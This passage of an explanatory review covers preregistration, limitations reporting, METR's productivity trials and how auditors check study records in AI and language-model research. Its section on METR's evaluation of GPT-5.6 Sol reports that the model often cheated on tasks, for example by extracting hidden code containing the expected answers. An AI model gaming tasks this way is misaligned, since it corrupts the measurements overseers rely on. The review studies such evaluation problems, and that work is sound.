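Of the remaining 11 combinations, four failed the test and seven were inconclusive. The fault that prompted the project, sending the correct answer to the model, did not meet the criterion in any of the four models. Xu and Chen caution that a fault can do harm without meeting the criterion. Their experiment shows that replication can reproduce an error, but the faults all came from one project, so the rate of 9 in 20 cannot be used to estimate how often this happens elsewhere.

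They also ran their audit checks on seven clean pipelines to count false alarms. The token comparison raised none, but one of the rules for reading the inputs raised an alarm on all seven, so it is useless for telling good pipelines from bad ones.

### A comparison missing from the plan

The second study reported the 34-point gain for Qwen3-14B, which still scored no better than a fixed answer would have. The registered test compared the improved prompts with the thinking-off setting, and the improved prompts scored much higher. The plan did not include a comparison with a fixed answer. Xu and Chen calculated the fixed answer's score only after they had the outputs, and they label that comparison as descriptive. If they had reported only what the plan required, readers would have seen a large improvement without learning that a fixed answer did at least as well.

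The detailed answers show how the prompts reached that score. One task asked whether a person would survive for ten years, and "Yes" was correct 84% of the time. With the two improved prompts, 95% and 98% of the model's readable answers were "Yes", compared with 16% with thinking off.

For the third study, Xu and Chen registered the missing comparison and looked for the same pattern in other models and tasks. In the confirmatory part, the improved prompts beat the fixed answer by 14 to 20 points on a set of sentences from financial news. This was the opposite of the earlier pattern, so the search had produced a real improvement.

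The pattern appeared again only in Autocast, the set of forecasting questions Xu and Chen had declared exploratory because it was slightly too small. There, the improved prompts scored within a point of the fixed answer on the test questions, and the models answered "no" at least 93% of the time. Under their plan, Xu and Chen could not claim this result as confirmation of an idea they already had reason to believe.

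### The deviation that cost a study its verdicts

In the fourth study, Xu and Chen examined why some searches end with a prompt that makes the model give the same answer nearly every time. They suspected that the questions used in the search were the cause. They ran 60 searches with two small models on two tasks, judging factual claims and answering questions from a prediction market. Some searches used equal numbers of questions for each label, and others used an 80:20 split. They then measured how often the models recognized the rarer label in a separate test.

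The models recognized it less often after the unbalanced searches in all four combinations of model and task. On the factual claims, the rate fell from 75% to 58% for one model and from 83% to 69% for the other. On the market questions, it fell from 19% to 1% and from 14% to 2%. The registered interval excluded zero in three of the four cases. Across the study, the analysis software labeled 5 of 12 claims as meeting their criteria.

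Xu and Chen withdrew all five labels because of a deviation they call D001. Their plan required them to compute a code for every request and log the codes before the replication stage. The software instead computed the codes in batches, just before sending each batch. They noticed this in time and disclosed it in a dated note as a change with no effect on the results. After they read the results, a review by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found that, under their rules, any departure from a registered procedure was a deviation, and any deviation made every claim in the study descriptive.

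They accepted this and acknowledge that they adopted the stricter reading after seeing the results. They are unlikely to have chosen it for convenience, because it meant giving up their findings.

The rule was probably too blunt, because it gave a late list of codes the same penalty as a changed scoring rule. Researchers could instead specify in the plan which kinds of deviation affect which claims. The registration also could not control what happened before it. Under the pilot's rules, its outputs were not supposed to change the hypotheses, but Xu and Chen added a hypothesis after seeing the outputs. They did so before registering, and dated the change.

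### A verdict written in advance

Panossian studied whether two language models would write more similar programs from a psychological theory if the prompt set out the theory more strictly. Psychologists usually state theories in prose, so anyone who turns one into a computer program has to fill the gaps, and two programmers may fill them differently.

Each statement was an ordinary conditional sentence in one format, while in the other the same phrases appeared under the labels HOLD FIXED, INTERVENE and REQUIRED DIRECTION. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 each wrote programs from descriptions of five theories, with 16 programs per theory in each format, for a total of 320. Software then changed the programs' inputs, first one at a time and then in pairs, and recorded how the outputs responded, without a language model judging the results.

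The plan had two main measures. One compared the distance between the two models' programs for the same theory under each format:

M = 2(d_prose − d_labels) / (d_prose + d_labels).

M is positive if the labels brought the programs closer together. The plan required an average M of at least 0.15, which means the distance had to be about 14% smaller with labels than with prose. The other measure was how often a program was closer to the other model's program for the same theory than to that model's programs for different theories. Guessing would give 50%.

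Panossian assigned the formats by 16 coin flips, one for each repetition. The flips came from a random number that NIST, the American standards agency, published after Panossian had sealed the plan. They could have produced 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different assignments. If the format makes no difference, swapping the two formats within a repetition only reverses the sign of that repetition's result. The p-value is therefore the share of these assignments that would have given an average at least as large as the observed one.

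To support the hypothesis, the results had to pass 27 criteria at both stages and with two ways of scaling the outputs, for a total of 108 evaluations. They passed 19 of them. The programs matched their partners in 47% to 52% of comparisons, about as often as guessing would, but the plan required 80%.

The plan also fixed how Panossian could report the results. If a valid run failed any criterion, the permitted sentence was "The registered renderer-effect hypothesis was not supported under the frozen SPECFORM conditions". The renderer is the format, and SPECFORM is the name of the trial. Panossian also had to list every failed criterion with the estimates and p-values.

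When the software changed two inputs at once, the labels did bring the programs closer together. With the raw outputs, this was the only one of 20 tests to pass a correction for multiple testing. With the outputs converted to ranks, the effect was about a tenth of the size and fell below the registered minimum. The plan doesn't specify which scaling gives the right size. Without the plan, a researcher could have reported only the more striking result from the raw outputs.

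A rule that requires all 108 evaluations to pass is very strict. If the evaluations were independent and each had a 99% chance of passing, all of them would pass only about 34% of the time. They overlap heavily, so the real chance would be higher. A narrow miss would therefore be weak evidence about whether the format helps. Only 19 passed, so the rule's strictness did not decide the outcome, though 16 repetitions could still be too few to detect a modest effect.

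The result applies to one pair of formats and two models, and registration does not make it more general. Panossian also classifies only two of the 25 statements as central to the published theories. The other 23 make the theories runnable as a program or help distinguish them from one another.

The second stage also broke one of its own validity rules. Panossian's plan allowed one attempt per run, but the software had to repeat three runs after a program that checks time stamps took too long. Under the plan, breaking this rule makes a run invalid, with no scientific conclusion. The paper nevertheless treats the stage as valid and reports "not supported".

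Panossian argues that the rule counts attempts and does not test the data. This is plausible, because repeating a fixed calculation on the same program should give the same output. But according to the paper, the plan puts validity first so that nobody can decide after seeing the numbers whether a problem was "fatal or cosmetic". On a plain reading of the plan, the second stage is invalid and counts neither for nor against the hypothesis. The overall claim would still fail, because it required both stages to succeed and the first stage failed on its own.

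Xu and Chen applied a strict rule to a lapse that seems to have been harmless, while Panossian set a strict rule aside. Both could have avoided the problem by planning for ordinary technical trouble, for example by specifying that if a calculation crashes before it reads any data, the researcher will repeat it and log both attempts.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and used harmless materials. In 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, 76 participants worked with ordinary internet access. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

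The registered primary outcome was completing three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants began. They registered the full statistical plan after the trial had started but before the analysts learned who was in which group.

A late plan matters less in a blinded trial. The analysts could see that few people were finishing the tasks, but if the blinding held, they could not see which group was doing better, so any change they made was as likely to weaken support for their hypothesis as to strengthen it. Two coordinators who collected the samples knew the group assignments, but they did not take part in scoring or analysis.

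In the late plan, Hong and colleagues replaced the test they had registered, which is unreliable when there are very few successes, with Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts. They also lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because they had given participants only small volumes of one ingredient and even the staff could not be expected to reach the old threshold with so little. They lowered the threshold after the trial ended but before unblinding.

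Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The p-value was 0.76. The originally registered test would have given about 0.64, so changing tests did not change the conclusion. Both tests were one-sided, so they could only detect a benefit from the models.

The trial could not have detected a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. Because the internet group had five successes, the model group would have needed 13 for a significant result. The 95% confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.62 times that rate.

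The individual tasks were secondary outcomes. In the model group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues had planned this second analysis only as support, and they did not correct for testing four tasks. If they had been free to choose their main result afterward, they could have chosen this one and reported a success.

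After the main analyses, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range.

| | Primary outcome | Pooled estimate |
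|---|---|---|
| Question | Did more people complete all three core tasks? | How much more likely is success on a typical task? |
| Ratio, models to internet only | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Choice of analysis | Outcome registered before the trial; final test registered before unblinding | Chosen after the trial because few people had completed the tasks |
| Status | Confirmatory, inconclusive about modest effects | Exploratory |

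(The two upper limits are equal by coincidence.) The results don't contradict each other, since they concern different questions and both ranges include no effect. But the pooled result is weaker evidence. Hong and colleagues fitted four versions of the pooled model and chose one by how well it predicted data left out of the fitting. This method is reasonable, and the other versions gave similar overall estimates. However, it is unclear whether they would have pooled the tasks if the primary outcome had been positive.

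The estimate of 1.42 is therefore worth testing in a new trial, which could register the pooled analysis, recruit more people and check whether the benefit appears again. The trial would have to use newer models, so it would test whether language models help now but would not settle what effect the 2025 models had.

### How common registration is

Registration remains uncommon even in studies of people, where it is easiest. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) combined 23 studies of programmers and students who worked with or without AI assistance, including a well-known trial by the research organization METR. They list "the widespread absence of preregistration" among the common problems with study quality. They registered their own analysis in December 2025, and their paper is a preprint.

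Ten of the 14 productivity studies were randomized trials, which already require planning, so registering the plans would have taken little extra work. Maier and colleagues judged 59% of the results to be at higher risk of bias. In the productivity studies, the average benefit was 0.50 standard deviations for higher-risk results and 0.08 for lower-risk results, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.089). The difference also reflects many aspects of study quality, so it can't show what registration would have changed.

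The 23 studies date from 2022 to 2025 and cover only programming. They don't show how often researchers preregister tests of changes to a model or its harness. Xu and Chen list nine other papers in that area with registered or frozen designs, but these are examples and don't show how common the practice is.

None of the three projects described here applied training, steering or unlearning to a model. Xu and Chen come closest to testing an intervention, because their second plan compared the tuned 1.7B model with the original that its developers had tuned. They registered the comparison as descriptive and limited in advance what they would conclude from it. The tuned model scored 63% on the ageing questions, compared with 22% for the original, and 7% on school mathematics, compared with 70%.

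Following their registered plan, Xu and Chen reported the loss in mathematics alongside the gain on the ageing questions. Reporting only the ageing questions would have made the tuning look like a clear success. However, they tested one finished model and did not repeat the training, so they cannot say whether the same training would have the same effects a second time.

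## How are confounds, limitations and blockers reported, and what makes a report useful?

Without a registered plan like Xu and Chen's, readers usually learn about a study's weaknesses only from what the researchers choose to disclose. Since late 2022, the main conferences on language research have required every paper to include a limitations section. Nearly all papers now comply, but the typical section is short and mostly lists what the researchers did not test.

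### What researchers write when they have to

Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, analyzed 16,067 limitations sections from papers at ACL and EMNLP, two leading natural language processing conferences, between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 10% of papers had a limitations section before the conferences required one. At EMNLP 2022, the first conference with the rule, 97.8% had one, and by EMNLP 2025 all of them did. Over those three years, 95 accepted papers broke the rule, though 50 of them discussed their limitations elsewhere in the text.

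The researchers used Google's Gemini models to split each section into passages and label them. The final set had 40 labels for kinds of limitation and 10 for other content, such as plans for future work. Two or three people also labeled each of 150 sections. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.644, and adding the model as another annotator gave 0.647. The model therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but people often disagreed, so small differences between labels mean little.

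The median length of a limitations section settled at about 140 to 150 words, while the average number of kinds of limitation covered rose from 1.6 at ACL 2020 to 3.0 at EMNLP 2025. Dividing the average length by these figures gives about 96 words for each kind in 2020 and 58 in 2025, including any sentences about other things. A researcher can name a problem in 58 words but will struggle to explain how it affects the results.

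The share of limitations sections with a scope limitation, meaning something the study did not cover, rose from about 30% in 2020 to over 65% in 2025. Limitations of the method became less common after 2021, and scope limitations overtook them at EMNLP 2022, when the rule took effect. Researchers who have to disclose something may prefer to disclose what they left out. But Thaeprasit and colleagues warn that the rapid spread of language models at the time could explain the change instead. The early figures are also less reliable, because fewer than 300 of the sections date from before the rule, and all of those came from researchers who had chosen to write one.

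The fastest-growing scope limitation was the size or type of model tested, which rose from one case in 2020 to 1,097 in 2025. Statements of this kind of limitation are usually true, but readers can often work them out from the methods section.

In 2025, 90 papers (1.4%) had a limitations section that named no limitation. In some of these sections, for example, researchers described extending the work beyond two datasets as future work without saying that they had tested only two. Blockers are even harder to find, since none of the 40 limitation labels is specifically for a planned experiment that failed or never ran, although such cases may fall under other labels, such as barriers to accessing resources.

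### Soft landings and preemptive buffers

Thaeprasit and colleagues also looked at what comes just before and after each limitation. They call it a "soft landing" when a limitation leads into future work or a reason the problem was unavoidable, and a "preemptive buffer" when a claim of strong results comes just before the limitation.

Future work is common in these sections, so it will often follow a limitation by chance. The researchers used a permutation test to account for this. Suppose a section has five passages in this order: strong result, limitation, future work, limitation, future work. Future work follows both limitations, a rate of 100%. If the passages are shuffled many times, a limitation followed by a different kind of passage will be followed by future work only 67% of the time, because two of the three other passages are about future work.

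Thaeprasit and colleagues shuffled the labels within each paper 2,000 times to estimate how often one kind of passage would follow another by chance. When a limitation was followed by a different kind of passage, that passage was about future work 40.2% of the time, compared with 32.8% after shuffling, and was a justification 19.7% of the time, compared with 17.0%. When a different kind of passage came just before a limitation, it was a claim of strong performance 17.5% of the time, compared with 11.8% after shuffling. The difference was clearest for admissions that a method had performed poorly, 23.3% of which came right after a claim of strong performance, compared with 9.1% in the shuffled data.

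Differences this large in so many papers are very unlikely to be due to chance, but habit could explain them. If researchers tend to open the section by restating their results and close it with future work, both patterns will appear even if nobody is trying to soften anything. Shuffling removes that habitual order along with any deliberate softening, so the test cannot separate the two. Thaeprasit and colleagues similarly say that the order of two passages does not prove they are connected or reveal what the researchers intended.

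Softening a limitation can also be useful if researchers name the experiment that would settle the question. "We leave other models to future work" gives the reader almost no information. Researchers were more likely than chance to follow some limitations with an account of what they had done about them. They did so after 24% of statements about test questions leaking into the training data, about twice the chance rate estimated by shuffling.

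### Why researchers hold limitations back

Thaeprasit and colleagues could study only what researchers wrote down, but in *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) asked researchers what they leave out. The team interviewed 20 machine learning researchers and six experts from neighboring fields, then surveyed four more machine learning researchers.

More than half of the participants raised the fear that disclosing limitations would get a paper rejected. One said that reviewers reject papers for mentioning too few limitations or too many, and so disclosed only a few of the ones they knew about. Another included three or four per paper, partly to avoid admitting too much to reviewers. A third had left out limitations that could harm society, because other machine learning papers did not mention them. Several admitted playing down limits on how widely their findings applied, because reviewers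 value general results.

Inexperience was another reason. Junior researchers had more trouble recognizing limitations, partly because few published papers discussed them. Advisors had told two of these researchers that they listed too many limitations.

Smith and colleagues note that their participants, who were volunteers, may have been more open to discussing limitations than most researchers. The interviews took place before ACL and EMNLP required a limitations section. That rule may have made disclosure feel more normal, but researchers who fear reviewers can still satisfy it with a few sentences about minor limitations.

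A longer list of limitations is not always better. One participant objected to speculative warnings, comparing them to advice for pregnant women that lasted for decades before anyone tested it and found no risk. Others worried about wasting readers' time on limitations that apply to nearly every paper.

Smith and colleagues responded with a worksheet and a set of guided activities called REAL ML. Researchers first consider three possible sources of limitations: constraints such as time and money, unexpected problems such as failed experiments, and their own decisions. They then list each limitation with its type and source, the alternatives they could have chosen, and what different readers need to know. In early versions, people who began with a list of types tended to stick to the examples on it, so the final version begins with sources.

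In one of the worksheet's examples, paid online workers labeled comments as toxic or harmless for a study. According to the entry, the workers had to rely on their own judgment, users of the platform could have done the labeling instead, and the paper's claims apply only to what these workers considered toxic. A reader can use these details but would learn little from the statement "toxicity is subjective."

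The full exercise takes at least an hour and three-quarters. All four survey participants tried it on papers they were writing and agreed it left them better prepared to write about their limitations. However, they were colleagues or close collaborators of the designers, and nobody compared limitations sections written with and without the worksheet. Smith and colleagues say a larger study is needed. The worksheet also cannot change how reviewers react, and several participants suggested giving reviewers a version of it.

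### What a useful statement contains

Smith and colleagues adapted their questions from a procedure that Ross and Zaidi proposed for medical papers. It has researchers state where in the study a limitation arose, explain its possible effects, discuss the alternatives, and describe what they did to reduce the problem. In a test of an intervention, the main claim is usually a number, so researchers can be more specific about the effects. A useful statement has five parts:

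- **The threat.** This is the particular feature of the study that could make a claim wrong.
- **The claim it touches.** Most papers make several claims, and a limitation may affect only one of them.
- **The likely direction and size of the bias.** The researcher should say whether the problem makes the effect look larger or smaller, and roughly by how much. If the researcher doesn't know, the statement should say so.
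- **What the researchers did about it.** This includes checks that did not help.
- **What would resolve it.** Ideally, this is an experiment that someone else could run.

Whether a limitation matters can depend on which way it biases the result. If a judge misses flattery mainly in the fine-tuned model's answers, as in the earlier example, readers should discount a positive result. If it misses flattery mainly in the original model's answers, the fine-tuning will look less effective than it is, so a positive result is more credible than it seems.

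One stock sentence that Thaeprasit and colleagues found often is that "our findings may not generalize to larger models". Suppose KM, the researcher in the earlier invented example, finds that fine-tuning Larch-8B lowers its agreement with false statements from 31% to 21%. KM could add the stock sentence, and it would be true. But a reader with a larger model would still not know whether to expect a smaller effect, a larger one or none. A more useful version would be:

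> We fine-tuned only Larch-8B, whose rate of agreement fell from 31% to 21%, so we have not shown that the training works on larger models. We expect a smaller fall in larger models. Without fine-tuning, Larch-70B agreed with only 12% of the statements we had put to the original Larch-8B, so its rate can fall by at most 12 percentage points. If training removed about a third of the agreement, as it did in Larch-8B, the fall would be about 4 points. We did not have the hardware to fine-tune Larch-70B. A test with about 880 statements per model would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 8%.

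KM needed one extra run on an existing model to write this. The estimate of 4 points assumes that the training removes a third of the agreement in the larger model. The actual share could be higher or lower, which would make the estimate wrong, but the reader can see the assumption and replace it.

The new statement is nearly as long as a typical limitations section, so a researcher with several limitations to report will have to choose among them. Any that could overturn the main claim should get the most space, and the rest can go in an appendix.

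The same five parts work for confounds. For a blocker, as in KM's log entry about the training run that stopped early, the reader also needs to know what the researchers had planned, what stopped them, and whether another team would meet the same obstacle.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, has published two reports on programmers' productivity that meet much of this standard. The earlier one, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), describes a randomized trial with 16 experienced programmers. They completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed their tasks in advance and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. METR paid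 them $150 an hour.

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Because the result was surprising, Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, including flaws in their own experiment. They found evidence that five contributed to the slowdown and evidence against six, and could not tell for the other ten. Some examples:

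| Possible explanation | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The programmers already knew their projects very well | They were slowed down more on familiar kinds of task | Probably contributed |
| AI led them to do more than the task required | Those who reported this were slowed down less | Unclear |
| People who rely on AI declined to take part | Nobody gave this reason during recruitment, but one participant later said they would be unlikely to join again | Unclear |
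| They had to use an unfamiliar code editor | Those with similar editors in both conditions still took 24% longer | Unlikely |
| They secretly used AI when it was not allowed | This happened in 3 of 54 screen recordings | Unlikely |

A reader who suspects that the code editor affected the result can see how Becker and colleagues tested that explanation and what they found. The evidence for each explanation is still weak because the trial was too small to test them separately, and the researchers caution against relying on any one of them.

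For one problem, Becker and colleagues could bound the bias. Other programmers had not yet reviewed the code from 27 tasks, so the time needed for corrections after review was missing. The researchers first filled the gaps with averages. They then made an extreme assumption, adding an hour of corrections to every unreviewed task in one condition and none in the other, and repeated this with the conditions swapped. The slowdown was 14% in one case and 23% in the other, so the missing times could not plausibly have produced the result.

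Becker and colleagues also reported an error after publication. In one chart, programmers with more than 50 hours' experience of the AI code editor Cursor appeared to be about 25% faster with AI, but that group had only one participant. A second participant then said they had misstated their experience and also had more than 50 hours, which would move the estimate to about zero. The researchers left the chart unchanged so that everyone's answers were treated the same way, and explained the error and its effect in a footnote.

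The paper also lists six claims that the trial does not support, including that AI fails to speed up most programmers and that future systems will not help in the same setting. METR (2025) later explained that overgeneralization had been an obvious concern.

### The follow-up that broke down

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer AI tools to see how AI's effect on productivity was changing. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) announced in February that the data were an unreliable measure of this effect, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

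Some developers refused to join a METR study that would have them do half of their tasks without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it thinks probably made the problem worse.

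METR published the estimates anyway. The returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result is clear evidence of a speedup. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) still found people online citing the notice for an 18% boost.

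The difference between the 19% slowdown and the 18% speedup is an unreliable measure of how much AI tools improved in less than a year, because only ten of the original 16 programmers returned, for lower pay, and they may have left out the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI by early 2026, but it bases this mainly on conversations with participants and calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

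The bias probably makes AI look less helpful than it is. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, saving two hours out of ten, or 20%. If she submits only the six tasks that AI does not help with, the trial will find no saving. If she also submits two of the tasks it does help with, the trial will find a saving of one hour in eight, or 12.5%. The coin flip makes the comparison fair for the tasks she submits, but the trial does not measure AI's effect on the tasks she keeps back.

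For this reason, METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speedup. This judgment accounts for bias but not random error, and the intervals are wide enough that the true speedup could still be below the estimates.

METR gives no figure for the size of the bias, though it notes that the problem seems to affect a minority of programmers and tasks. The size depends on how many tasks are missing and how much AI would have helped with them. Suppose AI saves 4% on the submitted tasks and would have saved 50% on the missing ones. If the missing tasks make up 10% of the programmers' work, the overall saving is about 9%. If they make up a third, it is about 19%. METR's survey reports how many programmers held tasks back but not how many tasks they held back, so it can't settle the size of the bias. In a future trial, programmers could list the tasks they decide not to submit and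 estimate how long each would take with and without AI.

METR also reports several problems that it considers less serious. Some participants were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is a confound because the finished tasks in the two conditions may not be comparable. If people gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is. Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken. Others said the quality of their work differed between the conditions.

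### Why this was also a blocker

The missing programmers and tasks are a limitation because they limit what we can conclude from the estimates of 18% and 4%. They are also a blocker because they stopped METR from carrying out its plan to track the effect of AI over time.

This is more than a limitation that calls for cautious interpretation, because a larger trial with the same recruitment wouldn't fix it. Another 500 programmers would narrow the interval but leave the estimate biased. METR expects the problem to get worse as AI improves, since programmers will be even less willing to work without it. Another team planning the same kind of trial needs to know this before it starts, even if it has no interest in METR's estimates.

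Becker and colleagues had seen a hint of the problem in the first trial, when one participant said they would be unlikely to take part again because they did not want to give up AI on half of their work. The paper listed the problem among the ten possible explanations with unclear effects, so readers can see that it had begun to appear before it disrupted the second trial.

METR is changing the design and describes several options. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay could persuade more people to follow the rules. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop participants from choosing which ones to submit, although the tasks would be less like their normal work. METR could also assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Participants would then be less selective about which tasks they submit, but this design would deter even more of the people who rely on AI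 and be less able to detect an effect.

METR also planned to use questionnaires, which do not require anyone to give up AI. In May 2026, it published a survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026). The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median answers to questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

The survey avoids the problem that stopped the trial but has other serious problems. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and the 2025 trial had shown that programmers can badly misjudge their own speed. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions about value. It could examine the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

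The trial probably underestimates the benefit of AI and the survey probably overestimates it, but the true figure does not have to lie between them. The studies involved different people and addressed different questions, and both could be wrong in ways that METR has not identified.

### Three time horizons for one model

Sometimes the problem is that researchers can defend more than one way to score a result. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on its attempt to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

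METR published the result under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. Discarding the attempts where it cheated assumes that, working honestly, it would have done about as well on those tasks as on comparable tasks where it did not cheat. Counting cheating as success assumes either that the model could have solved the task honestly or that finding a way around it is a skill worth measuring.

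The treatment of cheating changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. If METR had published only the figure from its standard rule, readers would have seen a plausible number without knowing how much it depended on that choice.

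METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. Even the lowest figure could be too high, because undetected cheating counts as success under all three rules.

METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which came from OpenAI. It also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

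Like the treatment of refusals, the treatment of cheating can reverse the result of an intervention. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Suppose a researcher tests a new prompt on 100 tasks:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Solved honestly | 50 | 55 |
| Cheated | 20 | 5 |
| Failed | 30 | 40 |
| Score if cheating counts as failure | 50% | 55% |
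| Score if the researcher discards cheating | 62.5% | 57.9% |
| Score if cheating counts as success | 70% | 60% |

The new prompt raises the score under one rule and lowers it under the other two. A researcher who expects cheating can register one rule for the primary outcome and commit to publishing the scores under all three.

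## What can an outside auditor check from these records?

METR disclosed the problems in its own trials, and readers mostly have to trust its account of them. In an external audit, people who did not run the study check its claims against its records. With good records, an auditor can confirm when the researchers finalized their plan, whether they reported what they had planned, and whether the published numbers follow from the saved outputs. It is much harder to rule out an earlier, unreported run of the study.

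Luo and colleagues tested an automated auditor and found it much more accurate when it had the logs and code than when it had only the paper.

### The order of an audit

| Step | What the auditor does | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Date the plan | Confirms that the plan existed before the test outputs | Plan with an outside time stamp; dated outputs |
| 2. Match the outcomes | Looks for each registered outcome in the paper, and for each reported outcome in the plan | Plan; paper and appendices |
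| 3. List the deviations | Compares the models, prompts, exclusions, sample size and analysis with the plan, and notes which differences the paper discloses | Plan; settings files; log of decisions |
| 4. Recompute the results | Runs the analysis again on the raw outputs | Every saved answer, including invalid ones; scores; analysis code |
| 5. Inspect the inputs and scoring | Reads what the model received and how the scorer marked its answers | Full requests; answer key; judge's prompt; human labels |

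The order of the steps matters because matching outcomes to a plan proves little if the researchers wrote the plan after seeing the results. The first three steps mostly involve comparing documents, but the last needs someone who understands the test.

Suppose an auditor checks the invented study by KM, who fine-tuned a model to agree less often with false statements. KM reports that agreement fell from 90 of 291 valid answers (31%) to 61 of 291 (21%). The dates are in order, the paper reports the registered outcome, and it discloses the change of judge. The auditor reruns the analysis and finds a fall of 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 17 and a p-value of about 0.006.

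The auditor then reads the 230 answers from the fine-tuned model that the judge did not mark as agreeing. If eight of them do agree with the user, the count rises from 61 to 69, the p-value rises to 0.051, and the result is no longer significant, even though the study would have passed the first four steps. KM's plan allowed the judge to disagree with the human labels on up to five of 100 pilot answers, so eight errors in 291 answers would not be surprising.

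The first four steps can also miss faults in the inputs, as they did with the leaked answers in Xu and Chen's earlier project. The auditor needs to see the requests that reached the model, which may differ from the ones the researchers meant to send. For each request in the study of theory formats, Panossian also retrieved the provider's record of the input, which would show if a fault in the researcher's software had altered the text before it reached the model.

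### How to prove that a plan existed

Proof that a plan hasn't changed usually starts with a hash, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if anyone edits it. With a standard method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. A researcher can therefore publish the code first and release the plan later. The auditor then recomputes the code from the released plan and checks that it matches the published one.

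(If the file is very short, a reader may be able to guess it. Someone who publishes the hash of the word "yes" has hidden nothing, because anyone can compute the hashes of "yes" and "no". Adding a long random string to the file prevents this.)

A hash does not contain a date, so the researcher needs another way to show when it existed. The simplest is to submit it to a public registry, which records the time of each submission and keeps a copy that the researcher cannot edit. Some registries also keep earlier versions of each entry. On ClinicalTrials.gov, for example, an auditor can look up what a trial's entry contained before the first patient enrolled.

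Many programmers keep their plans in a Git repository, which stores each saved version, or commit, with a hash that covers the files and all earlier versions. Changing an old commit therefore changes the hash of every later one. But the date on a commit comes from the researcher's own computer, so the researcher can set the clock back, or rebuild the whole history with new dates, as long as nobody else has a copy. A commit is better evidence once an outside hosting service has recorded when it arrived.

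RFC 3161 is an internet standard for time stamps from a trusted authority. The researcher sends the authority a hash of the plan, so the authority never sees the plan itself. The authority adds the time, signs the hash and the time with its private key, and returns the result. Anyone can check the signature against the authority's public certificate, but the auditor has to trust that the authority's clock was accurate and that its key stayed secret.

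OpenTimestamps avoids relying on a single authority by using Bitcoin, the digital currency, whose public ledger is very hard to alter. The process has three steps:

1. A server, called a calendar, collects hashes from many users. It joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash is left.
2. The server puts the last hash into a Bitcoin transaction, which becomes part of a dated block in the ledger.
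3. Each user gets the few hashes needed to recompute the path from their own file to the block. With a million files, the path has about 20 steps, since 2²⁰ is just over a million.

To backdate a plan, someone would have to rewrite the ledger from that block onward. Block times can be off by an hour or two, which rarely matters for a research plan. Panossian used an RFC 3161 time stamp and three OpenTimestamps calendars, so the date does not depend on any one service.

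### What a date cannot prove

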